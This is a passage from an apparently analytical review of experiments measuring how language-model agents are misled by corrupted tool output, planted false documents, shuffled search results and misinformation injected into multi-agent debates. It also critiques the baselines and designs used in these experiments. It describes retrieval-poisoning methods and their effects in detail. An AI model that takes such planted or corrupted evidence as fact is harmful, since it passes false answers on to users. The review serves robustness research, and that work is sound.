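The size of the harm, like a fall in accuracy, depends on how much an agent had to lose. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B had 2.9 points to lose and GPT-4o had 52.7, so the last column does not rank the models by how readily they trust misleading evidence. The only proprietary model tested was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, on 100 questions, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is too little to establish a trend among stronger systems.

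The two differences together do say something practical. Suppose that a share $p$ of an agent's runs receive only shuffled observations and the rest receive only clean ones. The agent's average score is then $(1-p)A_{\text{clean}} + pA_{\text{shuffled}}$, which equals the fallback score when

$$p = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{fallback}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{shuffled}}}.$$

The break-even point is 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21% for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o would do better without evidence if more than about a fifth of its runs went wrong in this way. A model that already knows many of the answers gains less from a tool and has more correct answers to lose when the tool is faulty.

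### What the oracle check can establish

The default retriever only matches titles and words, so the whole comparison might reflect poor retrieval. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with oracle retrieval, which returned a gold page even when nothing matched the query.

| Retriever | Clean | No Feedback | Shuffled | Benefit of clean evidence | Harm below fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
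| Default | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| Oracle | 54.9 | 22.6 | 4.8 | 32.3 | 17.8 |

With a better retriever, the benefit of clean evidence grew by 9.8 points and the harm from misleading evidence grew by 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues infer that a weak retriever can hide some of a tool's value but is not why misleading feedback is worse than none.

The inference is correct, but it follows from the design and needed no experiment. The agent sees nothing the retriever found under No Feedback, and it sees other paragraphs instead under Shuffled. The harm column compares these two conditions, so changing the retriever should not affect it, however much the agent trusts its tools. Even an agent that ignored all tool output would have passed this check, with a harm of about zero under both retrievers.

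The oracle run is still useful for deciding whether to use a tool at all. Clean evidence helps more with a better retriever, which raises Qwen2.5-7B's break-even point from 56% to 64%. Tool use can therefore remain worthwhile even if more runs contain misleading evidence.

Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that they tested no intermediate retriever, such as BM25 or a dense system. Adding one would not fix the check, because Shuffled would overwrite its results too. A retriever can reduce the harm only when true and misleading documents compete for places in the same results, as they do in DRNoise. Retriever quality could matter in Zhang and colleagues' Conflicting condition, where normal search resumes after the first call, but they report only one score for it, so their results don't show whether the oracle would have helped the agent recover.

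### Wrong answers or no answers?

Even when a comparison rules out differences in retrieval quality, an agent's near-zero score may result from running out of steps rather than from over-trust.

GPT-4o's average of 7.81 steps out of eight under Shuffled is some evidence for this. That leaves 19 unused steps across 100 runs, so at most 19 runs stopped early and at least 81 reached the eighth step. An agent that believed the first plausible page would usually have answered sooner. The average does not show how many of the runs that reached the eighth step gave an answer there and how many ended without one.

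Zhang and colleagues do not state how they scored runs that ended without an answer. Their loop follows ReAct, whose published code, *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023), submits an empty answer when a HotpotQA run reaches its step limit. An empty answer scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. If the same rule applied here, an agent that declined to answer from irrelevant text would score no better than one that confidently named the wrong band.

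The rule for handling runs that end without an answer can change scores considerably. Yao and colleagues tried replacing a missing answer with the most common of 21 answers that the model had reasoned out without tools. Exact match on HotpotQA rose from 27.4% to 35.1%, but accuracy on FEVER rose only from 60.9% to 62.0%. If most of GPT-4o's 81 long runs ended without an answer, a similar rule would remove much of its 49.9-point loss, because the model scores 52.7 F1 without evidence.

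Some of the other scores are also too low for an agent that usually answers. In a sample of 100 HotpotQA questions, Yang and colleagues found 27 that compare two things, such as which of two basketball players played for more teams. Many of these questions name both candidates or ask for a yes or no. An agent that guessed between two options would score about 13 points from these questions. Under Shuffled, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.3 F1 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.1. Believing irrelevant paragraphs is unlikely to make a model wrong on nearly every two-way choice, so many of these runs probably ended without a usable answer. Llama's fallback score of 2.9 may also reflect trouble finishing the task more than a lack of knowledge.

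The FEVER results are the clearest sign that something besides belief affects the agents' answers. Thorne and colleagues report that random guessing among the three labels scores about 33% on the benchmark's balanced development set. Under Shuffled, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 11.0% of the claims correctly (32 of 292) and Llama-3.1-8B labelled 3.1% correctly (9 of 292). Irrelevant text gives an agent no consistent reason to choose the wrong label, so an agent that was merely confused by it should score near chance.

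Scores this low could result from counting unanswered runs as errors or from the choice of claims. Zhang and colleagues used a filtered subset of FEVER without stating the filter. If it removed the claims whose correct label is "not enough information", an agent that noticed that the paragraphs were useless would naturally choose that label and get every remaining claim wrong. Thorne and colleagues also expect a system to choose that label when its retrieved evidence is irrelevant. A score of 3.1% could then come from an agent that believed nothing it read. Both explanations are conjectures, but a count of unanswered runs and a breakdown of the chosen labels would test them.

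### Stronger evidence for over-trust

Other results from Zhang and colleagues bear more directly on trust. Under Plausible, where every search returns a distractor page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 F1, about twice its Shuffled score but still 12.8 points below the fallback. The inversion therefore does not depend on blatantly wrong text, since an ordinary search engine could return pages like these by mistake. But Plausible still returns no gold pages, and the low score could again come from wrong answers or from fruitless searching.

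The calculator test is more persuasive. Qwen2.5-7B attempted 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, with a calculator. The corrupted calculator shifted whole-number results by roughly 10%, and by at least 1, and decimal results by at least 0.5. For example, it might return 264 instead of 240. If the agent repeated a calculation, it got the same wrong number. The model solved 83% of the problems with a correct calculator, 52% in the fallback and 14% with the corrupted calculator.

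Here the calculator returns a specific false value that the agent can carry into its answer. The agent always has a number to work with, so it has less reason to keep searching until its steps run out. It failed at least 38 problems that it could solve without the calculator, as we would expect if it over-trusted the tool. Zhang and colleagues call the test a pilot, and it covers one model. They also do not report how many wrong answers matched the values that would follow from the corrupted results, so the evidence that the agent adopted those results is indirect.

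They also corrupted a single step at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B, corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the damage that corrupting every result did, which they call "concentrated anchoring". GPT-4o did much better with one bad result but collapsed when every result was bad, which they call "distributed trust collapse". They present both terms as descriptions, not mechanisms. Fruitless searching could explain GPT-4o's pattern at least as well as misplaced trust. An agent that discards a bad page and searches again will recover if the next page is good, but will use up its steps if every page is bad.

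An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by making the agent answer both before and after a tool call. *ToolGate* (2026) did this with agents that answer questions about images. In 309 cases the agent's first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, and the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). The agent had to answer both times, so these reversals cannot be runs that ended without an answer. An automatic annotator decided which outputs were wrong, so the count may contain some errors. The rate also describes a single call in a visual task, so it can't be compared directly with losses from an entire run of bad searches.

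### Recovery when good evidence returns

Misleading evidence did much less damage when it stopped after the first search. In the Conflicting condition, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 F1, 16.8 points above the fallback and only 5.7 below the clean score. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to persistent misleading feedback.

This result is in tension with the finding that, for the same model, one bad first result causes much of the damage. The single-step test counts a run as a success if its F1 is at least 0.6, whereas the Conflicting score is an average F1. That difference in metrics is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy, and Zhang and colleagues do not reconcile the two results.

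An independent experiment also found that agents often recover. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful HotpotQA runs, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tool outputs. Across 3,175 altered runs with three models and six kinds of alteration, 87.5% of the runs that the evaluators judged still reached the right answer. The rate depended mainly on the model, at 94–98% for GPT-4.1 and 71–78% for Llama-3.3-70B.

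An agent can recover from misleading evidence without detecting the error, because later true evidence can correct its answer. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the right answer without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when it was fluent and wrong. Agents with a high recovery rate may therefore still place a good deal of trust in false evidence.

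Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the first step predicts failure. They trained a simple statistical model on features such as the length of the first thought and the word overlap between the question, the query and the returned title. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. On a mixture of Clean, Shuffled and Plausible runs, the AUC was 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.849 for Llama-3.1-8B. When they applied the statistical model to Qwen2.5-7B's Conflicting runs, the AUC fell to 0.516.

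Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that later evidence can undo an early error, but there may be a simpler explanation. In the mixture, a title that doesn't match the query often means the run comes from a corrupted condition, and corrupted runs usually fail. Every Conflicting run starts with a distractor, so among them a mismatched title no longer separates the runs that fail from those that succeed.

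Expressions of doubt in the first step also correlated with failure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent can sound doubtful and still follow misleading evidence. They may be right, but the same correlation would appear if agents correctly doubted a useless page and never received a better one.

### Why rejecting bad evidence helps so little

Zhang and colleagues tried two simple repairs on HotpotQA at corruption rates of 30%, 50% and 70%: a warning in the prompt that tool output might be unreliable, and an automatic check outside the model. For each query, the check draws two results independently and divides the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the ratio is at least 0.5, the agent receives the result. Otherwise it receives a message that there are no results. The table gives the change in F1.

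| Repair | Model | 30% corrupt | 50% corrupt | 70% corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Warning | Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Repeat-query check | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Repeat-query check | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The warning always helped, but by less than six points. In *ToolGate*, a sceptical prompt also helped only partly when a tool falsely reported that an object in the picture was absent.

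The check is more informative, because it let no corrupted result through to Qwen2.5-7B at any of the three rates, yet the gain was at most 5.9 points. Zhang and colleagues call such repairs fallback-limited, because the agent has to rely on what it already knows once the check has removed a bad observation. This must be true under persistent corruption, since an agent that rejects every bad observation is left in the No Feedback condition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.3 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9.

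To test the idea within one model, Zhang and colleagues split the 300 questions by whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer them closed-book. At 70% corruption, the check raised the success rate by 27.4 points on the 73 questions the model could answer and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other 227. Splitting the questions by success under No Feedback gave a larger contrast, with a gain of 50.0 points against a loss of 5.4. That contrast is partly circular, because the check rejected 92% of all observations at 70% corruption, so each run nearly repeated the No Feedback run that had defined the split. The results did not consistently meet the significance threshold that Zhang and colleagues had set in advance for both groups of questions, so they treat the pattern as suggestive.

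The check's acceptance counts suggest another reason for the disappointing gains. If each of the two results is independently corrupt with probability $c$, both are clean with probability $(1-c)^2$.

| Corruption rate | Share of single results that are clean | Chance that both results are clean | Share that the check accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 51% (527 of 1,043) |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 23% (257 of 1,106) |
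| 70% | 30% | 9% | 8% (106 of 1,279) |

The last two columns agree closely, so the check apparently accepted a result only when both draws were clean. It therefore also discarded clean evidence whenever the second draw was corrupt. At 70% corruption, an agent would see clean evidence on about 30% of its calls without the check and about 8% with it.

Losing clean evidence would explain why the check harmed Llama-3.1-8B, which had almost no fallback and so depended on good pages. It would also explain the small losses on questions that Qwen2.5-7B could not answer unaided, since removing only bad evidence should rarely make those worse. The experiment thus mixes the harm from a poor fallback with the harm from an overcautious filter. An evaluator could separate the two by using the simulator's record of which observations are corrupt and withholding only those.

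## What should the misleading condition change, and what should it be compared with?

When Zhang and colleagues replaced an agent's search results with off-target paragraphs, the agent both lost the true evidence and received misleading text. Either change could lower its score. To measure over-trust, an evaluator has to decide which of the two the misleading condition should change, and then compare it with a condition that differs only in that respect.

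### Replacing the true evidence or adding to it

In a replacement design, false or off-target evidence replaces the true evidence. In an addition design, the evaluator adds false evidence and leaves the true evidence available, as DRNoise does with its one false document.

For the question about Andrew Wood's earlier band, suppose an experimenter plants a page claiming that he had sung in Green River. In a replacement design, the agent can find only this page. If it answers "Green River", it may have trusted the page too readily, but it also could not have reached "Malfunkshun" unless it already knew the answer. In an addition design, the true article is still in the collection, so the agent could have found it and compared the two.

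True evidence can be present or absent, and so can false evidence, which gives four conditions. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | No false evidence | False evidence present |
|---|---|---|
| True evidence present | Clean: 80% | Both: 40% |
| True evidence absent | Neither: 60% | False only: 25% |

A replacement design compares "clean" with "false only", and an addition design compares "clean" with "both". The loss under replacement is the sum of two steps, and there are two routes from one corner of the table to the other:

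$$\text{clean} - \text{false only} = (\text{clean} - \text{neither}) + (\text{neither} - \text{false only})$$
$$\text{clean} - \text{false only} = (\text{clean} - \text{both}) + (\text{both} - \text{false only}).$$

The next table shows each contrast, in percentage points, for three invented agents. Agent A has the accuracies above. Agents B and C also score 80% with clean evidence and 25% with false evidence only. They each score 75% with both kinds of evidence, but with neither, agent B scores 30% and agent C scores 60%.

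| Contrast | What it measures | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean − false only | Loss in a replacement design | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Clean − neither | Benefit of true evidence | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Neither − false only | Harm of false evidence when the agent has only its memory to set against it | 35 | 5 | 35 |
| Clean − both | Harm of false evidence when true evidence is available | 40 | 5 | 5 |
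| Both − false only | Benefit of true evidence when false evidence is present | 15 | 50 | 50 |

A replacement experiment would show the same 55-point loss for all three agents. Almost all of Agent B's loss comes from no longer having the evidence it needs. Agent C gives up correct answers for false ones when nothing contradicts the false evidence, but rarely does so when it can also find the correct evidence. Agent A follows the false evidence in both situations. Adding the "neither" condition distinguishes B from the other two, but only the "both" condition distinguishes A from C.

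Two of these comparisons are relevant to over-trust. Comparing "neither" with "false only" tests whether the agent trusts the tool's output over its own knowledge, and comparing "clean" with "both" tests whether it trusts that output over the other available evidence.

Zhang and colleagues have results for three of the four conditions. With shuffled paragraphs, Qwen2.5-7B loses 40.1 points on HotpotQA, of which 22.5 come from the missing true evidence and 17.6 from the shuffled paragraphs themselves. Their Conflicting condition comes closest to the "both" condition, but its misleading page comes first and the true evidence can only follow.

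Adding a false document can also remove a true one, because search tools usually return a fixed number of results and the new document pushes another out. An evaluator can avoid this by lengthening the list by one result, or can measure the effect by adding a harmless document in the same position instead and seeing how much accuracy drops.

### Five baselines

The harm from false evidence is always a difference from some other score, and evaluators have at least five to choose from.

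| Baseline | What the agent receives | What else differs from the misleading condition |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer | The question, with no tools | The prompt, the loop and the need to search |
| No-feedback fallback | The usual loop, with no task evidence from the tool | The agent has no text to read |
| Irrelevant text | Text about something else | The text is off-topic as well as harmless |
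| Neutral text | On-topic text that supports neither the correct answer nor the false one | Nothing except the false support |
| Clean evidence | The tool's unaltered output | In a replacement design, the agent also has the true evidence |

The first two baselines both leave the agent with only what it already knows, but they give different scores. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73 of 300 HotpotQA questions correctly (24.3%) when Zhang and colleagues asked it directly, and 60 (20.0%) when it worked through the search loop without feedback. The choice of baseline alone therefore changes the estimated harm by 4.3 points. These totals do not show how many questions the model got right only in the loop and how many only when asked directly.

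The loop can lower the score because the agent must use steps on searches that return nothing and still produce an answer in the required form. A small change to the loop can affect the score as much as the loop itself. When Llama-3.1-8B had to write a plan before searching, its fallback score fell from 2.9 F1 to 0.7. Corrupted evidence lowered the score to 0.0, but that was a drop of only 0.7 points, so even very harmful evidence would have looked almost harmless.

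The better baseline of the two depends on the purpose of the comparison. The closed-book answer is better for choosing between an agent and a plain chatbot, because asking the model directly is the real alternative. To find out what the misleading text did, the no-feedback fallback is better because it keeps the prompt, commands and step limit the same.

Even the fallback, where the agent gets no results, differs from the misleading condition in the amount of text as well as in truth. A misled agent has several paragraphs to read, and any extra text might distract it. Using neutral text as the comparison removes this difference. If a page about Wood's childhood lowers the score as much as the page about Green River, the false claim did no additional harm.

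### False, irrelevant and empty passages

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) ran several of these controls together. They asked three open models (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) 1,142 questions from three sets. In one set, the questions are factual and require several steps; in another, the model judges whether an action is ethical; in the third, it chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. The models had no tools. Each prompt contained either the question alone or the question followed by a passage introduced as extra information.

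The passage was one of five kinds:

- a false passage about the question, which a language model had written to suggest a wrong answer
- a true passage about the question that supported the right answer
- a false passage written for some other question
- a true Wikipedia passage on another topic
- filler made of topic-neutral sentences, as long as the average false passage for that question.

The false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and the task. The filler and the two irrelevant passages changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except that GLM-4.7 lost 19 points on the ethics questions when it read a false passage written for another question. Perhaps some of those passages make general claims about what is acceptable, which would also apply to other scenarios.

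These controls rule out length and distraction as the main causes. Becker and colleagues also rewrote each false claim in eight styles, such as rumour, propaganda and satire, and no style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third.

Their single-model test covers every condition in the two-by-two table except "both". The difference between the relevant true passage and the relevant false one was 20 to 44 points, which corresponds to the loss in a replacement design. Compared with the question alone, the false passage caused a loss nearly as large, at 12 to 43 points. So most of the replacement loss probably came from the false passage rather than the absence of the true one, which makes sense because the models could often answer the questions unaided.

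An irrelevant Wikipedia passage in a prompt barely lowered scores. The shuffled HotpotQA paragraphs were also genuine Wikipedia text that stated no false answer, yet the search agents scored up to 50 points below the fallback with them. A model that reads one irrelevant passage can ignore it and answer, so the difference supports the earlier suspicion that many agents searched in vain until they ran out of steps. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models and questions differ.

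A planted passage also has to mislead, and many of these did not. For example, one question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855, which is Cambodia. The plain false claim written for it is that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, which often confuses travellers. A model could treat this claim as true and still answer "Cambodia". Becker and colleagues had two other language models judge whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one. Only 27% of the passages for the factual questions and 37% of those for the ethics questions passed both judges.

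The difference in effect was large. On the ethics questions, plain false claims that had passed the check lowered Llama-3.3's accuracy by 57 points, and the others lowered it by 14. An evaluator who skips this check may conclude that a model resists misinformation when the misinformation was merely weak. (Two of the three tested models also served as the judges, so the check favours passages that those models find convincing.)

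### Matching the exposure

The rest of the experiment tests whether debate protects against misinformation, as researchers have suggested. In a debate, several copies of a model discuss a question over several turns and then settle on an answer. Becker and colleagues gave the false passage to none, one, two or all of three debaters. They compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies of the same model that answered separately, with the same number having seen the passage.

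When one of the three debaters had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the majority vote. On the ethics questions it was 7 to 12 points worse under voting, because the misinformed debater sometimes persuaded the other two, who would have outvoted it if all three had answered separately. Debate would have looked robust compared with a single misinformed model, but mostly because two of the debaters had never seen the passage. When two or three debaters were misinformed, debate helped in many cases, by up to 24 points under voting.

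Adoption rates need a baseline too. Uninformed debaters sometimes switched to the misinformed debater's answer, but they switched at least as often to the answer of an uninformed debater who disagreed with them, so switching alone doesn't show gullibility. The misinformed answer spread mainly because the misinformed debater disagreed with the others more often.

For a similar reason, a test of a remedy needs a condition with true evidence. When every debater had read a false passage, adding one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points under voting. The same sentence had no significant effect when the passage was true. Without this second result, we couldn't tell whether the warning had just made the models ignore everything they were given.

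### When documents do worse than no documents

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses closed-book answers as the baseline for testing models with evidence that people wrote naturally. Its benchmark, RAGuard, contains 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates, each rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 Reddit posts. The model must classify each statement as true or false.

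Zeng and colleagues tested eight models with no documents ("zero-context"), with the five posts a dense retriever ranked highest, and with only misleading posts. They call the last condition a form of oracle retrieval, but "oracle" here means that the experimenters supplied posts linked to the statement, not that the posts were gold.

| Model | Zero-context | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
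|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

Every model did worse with retrieved posts than with none, and with misleading posts every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The average over the eight models fell from 65.0% to 36.5%, or by 28.5 points. Zeng and colleagues report an average fall of 46.5% relative to the zero-context score, but this matches their table only if OLMo-1B is left out. With all eight models, the relative fall is about 43.5%.

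This compares "neither" with "false only", so the models had only their own knowledge to weigh against the posts. The result shows that posts like these can override correct answers, but three features of the design make the size of the effect hard to interpret.

A post was labelled "misleading" if GPT-4, judging the statement from that post alone, contradicted PolitiFact. A model that read every such post as GPT-4 did, and always followed the post, would score 0% in the last column. Scores of 27% to 46% therefore mean that the models often went against the post or read it differently. The labels do not seem to depend heavily on GPT-4's quirks, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash largely agreed with them, and the closely related GPT-4o was among the least affected models.

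The two conditions may also cover different statements. Only 788 of the 2,648 statements have a misleading post. If the zero-context score covers all 2,648, part of the fall could be because those 788 are harder. An evaluator can rule this out by reporting the zero-context score on the same 788. The prompts also differ, because the one with documents warns that the context may be irrelevant or incorrect.

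The third difficulty is that harmless text also lowers accuracy. Zeng and colleagues label 72.5% of the posts "unrelated". These posts are on the topic of the statement but do not help to settle it, so they are close to neutral evidence. Llama 3's accuracy was 62.5% with no context, 50.2% with unrelated posts and 36.8% with misleading posts, so almost half of the total loss may have occurred without any misleading content.

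Accuracy may have fallen to 50% because the prompt required a "true" or "false" answer, with no option to say that the evidence was insufficient, and not because neutral posts confused the model. A model that treats unsupported statements as false would be right on the 49.7% of statements that are false and wrong on the rest. Counting how often each model answered "false" would test this explanation.

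### One false article at the top of the results

*The Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) used an addition design in an artificial internet. A language model generated thousands of linked articles about invented events, with a record of which claims were true. Agents could search and open these articles with practically no limit on the number of calls. In the adversarial condition, one false article written for the question was the top result of the first search, and all the true articles remained available.

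The test covered 587 questions, each of which the agents attempted ten times in both conditions.

| Model | Accuracy without the planted article | Accuracy with it | Share of accuracy lost | Average tool calls without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% | 6.45 and 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% | 3.88 and 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% | 1.83 and 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% | 1.14 and 1.13 |

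People who attempted a sample of the questions scored 98% without the planted false article and 93% with it, so the questions remained solvable. The agents searched barely more often when the article was present, which suggests that they seldom looked for confirmation. GPT-5's accuracy fell by the most percentage points, and GPT-4o lost the largest share of its original accuracy.

These results are much better evidence of over-trust than a replacement experiment could give, because the agent could have found the truth by searching. But it may not have seen it. Search results showed only titles, short extracts and site names, and an agent needed a second call to read an article. GPT-4o averaged 1.13 calls per run, and 7% of its runs made five or more. The other runs must have averaged fewer than one call, so some made none and saw neither the truth nor the false article. The small model o4-mini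 averaged 0.04 calls and scored 0.0% with the planted article, compared with 0.3% without it. These scores don't measure its trust in search results, because it almost never searched.

The comparison condition already contained falsehoods, because the generator wrote misinformation into the articles on each topic and 43% of the sites had low credibility by design. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding one more false article, written to fit the question and placed first. Shah and Ozgur also removed questions that a strong model answered correctly without tools. This makes it unlikely that the agents answered from memory, but it leaves the closed-book score close to zero. No false article could lower an agent's score far below that, so the benchmark cannot show a value inversion.

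Because the planted article always came first in the adversarial condition, the drop combines the effect of the article with that of its position. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the position separately for deep-research agents, which plan an investigation, search many times and write a long report. With ten results per search, 66.2% of the reports adopted the false conclusion when misleading documents were at the front of the results, and 64.5% did when they were at the back. An agent can easily read all ten results. Position could matter much more in a longer list, or with an agent that opens only the first result.

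### True statements about a different question

Accurate evidence can still mislead. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and changed each question slightly so that it had a different answer. They added documents that correctly answered the changed questions. In their example, the agent has to name the official Best Picture winner from the Academy Awards ceremony where the presenters first announced the wrong film. It finds a document that correctly states which film they announced first.

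Across three models and four benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The largest fall was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch on the search benchmark xbench. Accuracy rose in one of the twelve model-benchmark pairs, from 43.0% to 52.3% for Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. In at least one case, Gemini 3 Flash used the neighbouring answer as a clue.

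Zhang, Huang and colleagues also counted how often the agents gave the neighbouring answer, which is more informative than the fall in accuracy. Tongyi DeepResearch gave that answer in 36.3% of its BrowseComp-Plus runs, although its accuracy fell by only 7.7 points, from 27.0% to 19.3%. Most of the runs that gave the neighbouring answer were on questions the model had got wrong anyway.

Checking only whether sources are reliable would not protect an agent here, because the documents are reliable. The agent would have to check whether each document answers the question it was asked. When GPT-5 mini was prompted to do this, the share of neighbouring answers on xbench fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. This suggests that such errors are partly a failure to match evidence to the question, so an evaluator should not count them all as excessive trust in a source.

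In the web-search version of this experiment, adding documents can displace true evidence. The experimenters mixed the new documents with ordinary Google results, ranked them all by similarity to the query, and returned the usual number of results. Documents about an almost identical question will rank high, and each one takes the place of a Google result.

The agents also differed in how much of the added material they read. On xbench, Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points. In an analysis of one run per question, extracts from the added documents appeared in all 100 runs for each of Gemini and Tongyi, but Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. Gemini's loss might therefore be smaller because it rarely opened the documents, and we can't tell from this result how it would have judged their full text.

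### When the misleading material arrives

An agent that sees false evidence early can still correct itself, as agents did in 87.5% of the judged runs in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*. The altered tool output there replaced the original only temporarily, because the agent could search again and find it.

The experimenters altered only runs that had originally succeeded, so the starting accuracy is 100% by construction. Some of these successes may have been lucky, and an agent that resumed from the same point with nothing altered might also sometimes fail. To measure the harm from the alterations, the evaluator has to subtract the failure rate of such unaltered reruns from the 12.5% of altered runs that ended wrongly.

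Zhu and colleagues introduced false material at three points in a deep-research workflow. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote a specific false conclusion with supporting documents. They ran two agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models.

| When the misleading documents arrived | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Before the research began | 40.5% |
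| During the search for evidence | 44.2% |
| Just before the agent wrote its report | 85.5% |

Material that arrives early can be dropped during later searches, summaries and drafts, and the agent has time to find something that contradicts it. Neither can happen when material arrives just before the report, so the late figure does not show that agents trust late evidence more. The difference between the frameworks fits this explanation. WebThinker, which condenses its evidence and drafts the report section by section, adopted the conclusion in 27.7% of reports when the documents came first, against 53.3% for DeerFlow. When the documents came last, the rates were 87.7% and 83.3%.

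Other experiments found differences in the same direction. Becker and colleagues found that debaters adopted a misinformed peer's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that peer spoke last in each turn, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. In *Lazy Grounding*, 9 of 100 runs gave the neighbouring answer when the document appeared in an early turn and 15 of 100 when it appeared in a late one, a difference that could be due to chance.

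Without misleading documents, no report in Zhu and colleagues' study reached the false conclusion. With a single misleading document, 54.7% did. The zero baseline makes it easy to attribute the adoptions to the documents, but it is less clear how much true evidence contradicted them. Some of the false conclusions are that a nonexistent study, method or event exists, and an ordinary web search rarely returns a page stating that something does not exist. For those tasks, the condition lies somewhere between "both" and "false only".

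### Why the effects cannot be ranked

Comparing these results does not show that a top-ranked false article does about eight times as much harm as a true answer to a neighbouring question.

| Experiment | What the experimenters changed | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Added a false passage to a prompt without other evidence | All questions | Accuracy fell by 12 to 43 points |
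| Zeng and colleagues | Supplied only misleading posts | Closed-book answers | Accuracy fell by 28.5 points on average |
| Shah and Ozgur | Added one false article at the top of the results | Questions that a strong model could not answer unaided | GPT-5's accuracy fell by 46.9 points |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | Added true documents about a neighbouring question | All questions | Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average |
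| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | Replaced one tool output, then returned unaltered ones | Runs that had succeeded | 87.5% of judged runs still correct |
| Zhu and colleagues | Added one misleading document | Reports without the false conclusion | 54.7% of reports adopted it |

The last column contains three different measures. A fall in accuracy measures net losses across all questions, a recovery rate covers only questions that the agent had solved, and an adoption rate includes questions that it would have got wrong anyway. The same behaviour can therefore produce very different figures. For example, if an agent solves 40 of 100 questions and an altered tool output makes it fail 5 of those 40 (12.5%), the recovery rate is 87.5% and accuracy falls by 5 percentage points.

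Even if all the results were converted to one measure, they would not be comparable, because the agents had different means of resisting the misleading text. A model with one passage in its prompt can rely only on memory, while an agent in the synthetic web could search without limit but its memory was no help. The researchers also selected their material differently. RAGuard classed posts as misleading because GPT-4 had answered wrongly when using them, while many of the false passages that Becker and colleagues wrote were too weak to mislead anyone. All these effects also depend on how often the agent read the planted text. Some experiments placed it directly in the prompt, while at the other extreme agents opened only 2 planted documents in 100 runs.

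Comparisons within one experiment are much safer if only one factor varies. The deep-research results can support the claim that timing matters more than search rank, because Zhu and colleagues varied each while keeping the tasks, agents and measure of adoption the same. To compare a false article with a true answer to a neighbouring question, an experimenter would have to give each to the same agent, on the same questions and in the same position, and count how often the agent adopts each after reading it.

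## Why do agents adopt a false answer when the true records can still be found?

When GPT-5.4 searched a collection that held all the true records and one false document, it gave the false document's answer on 87 of 100 tasks. It had usually stopped searching before finding a complete set of records. But most of the runs that did find a complete set ended with the false answer too, so stopping early can't be the whole explanation.

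### Indirect records against a direct claim

These results come from *DRNoise*, which uses two sets of records written for each task, called routes. Either route is enough to work out the answer, but no single record states it. The agent searches all 1,650 records, about eight per route, alongside the BrowseComp-Plus documents. The noisy condition adds only the false document, which states the false answer directly.

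In the supplier task, the agent has to find which supplier had a valid certificate and three punctual deliveries, and it can reach the answer by two routes. The first starts with a directory that lists Brindle Components as vendor V-73 and Orison Fabrication as V-18. The agent has to join this directory with records of certificate expiry dates, each vendor's shipments, and scheduled and actual arrival times. The second route uses payment records, where Brindle is account AC-204 and Orison is AC-771, and records of arrivals at the gate.

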